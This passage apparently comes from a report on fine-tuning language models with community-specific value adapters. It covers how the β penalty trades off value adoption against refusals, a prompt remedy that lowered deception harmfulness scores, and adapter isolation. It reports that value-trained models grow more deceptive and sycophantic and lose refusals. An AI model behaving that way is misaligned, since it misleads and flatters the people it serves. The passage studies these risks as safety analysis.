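Keeping the model closer to the reference model usually weakened the trait the team wanted, and most of the loss came between β = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Their refusal results are for β = 0.1, so they do not show how much safer a higher value would make the model. A project can test this by training at three or four values of β and plotting how well each model matches its community's preferences against its refusals and accuracy. A lower learning rate also keeps the change small, with a similar risk that the model learns too little.

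Choi and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no further training: telling models to disregard the value linked to a particular risk. For deception, this lowered the value-trained models' harmfulness score from 3.43 to 2.69. An ordinary instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.91, and both instructions together lowered it to 2.54. With newer models that had no values training, the ordinary safety instruction usually worked better than the instruction to disregard a value. In a cultural adapter, disregarding a value also removes part of what the community trained it to express, so this instruction should apply only to requests that a filter has flagged as harmful.

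Keeping each community's adapter separate and loading it only for people who choose it prevents the harm that Bielik's American adapter did to Chinese groups. It does not prevent sycophancy, toxicity or the loss of refusals, because these affect the people who chose the adapter.
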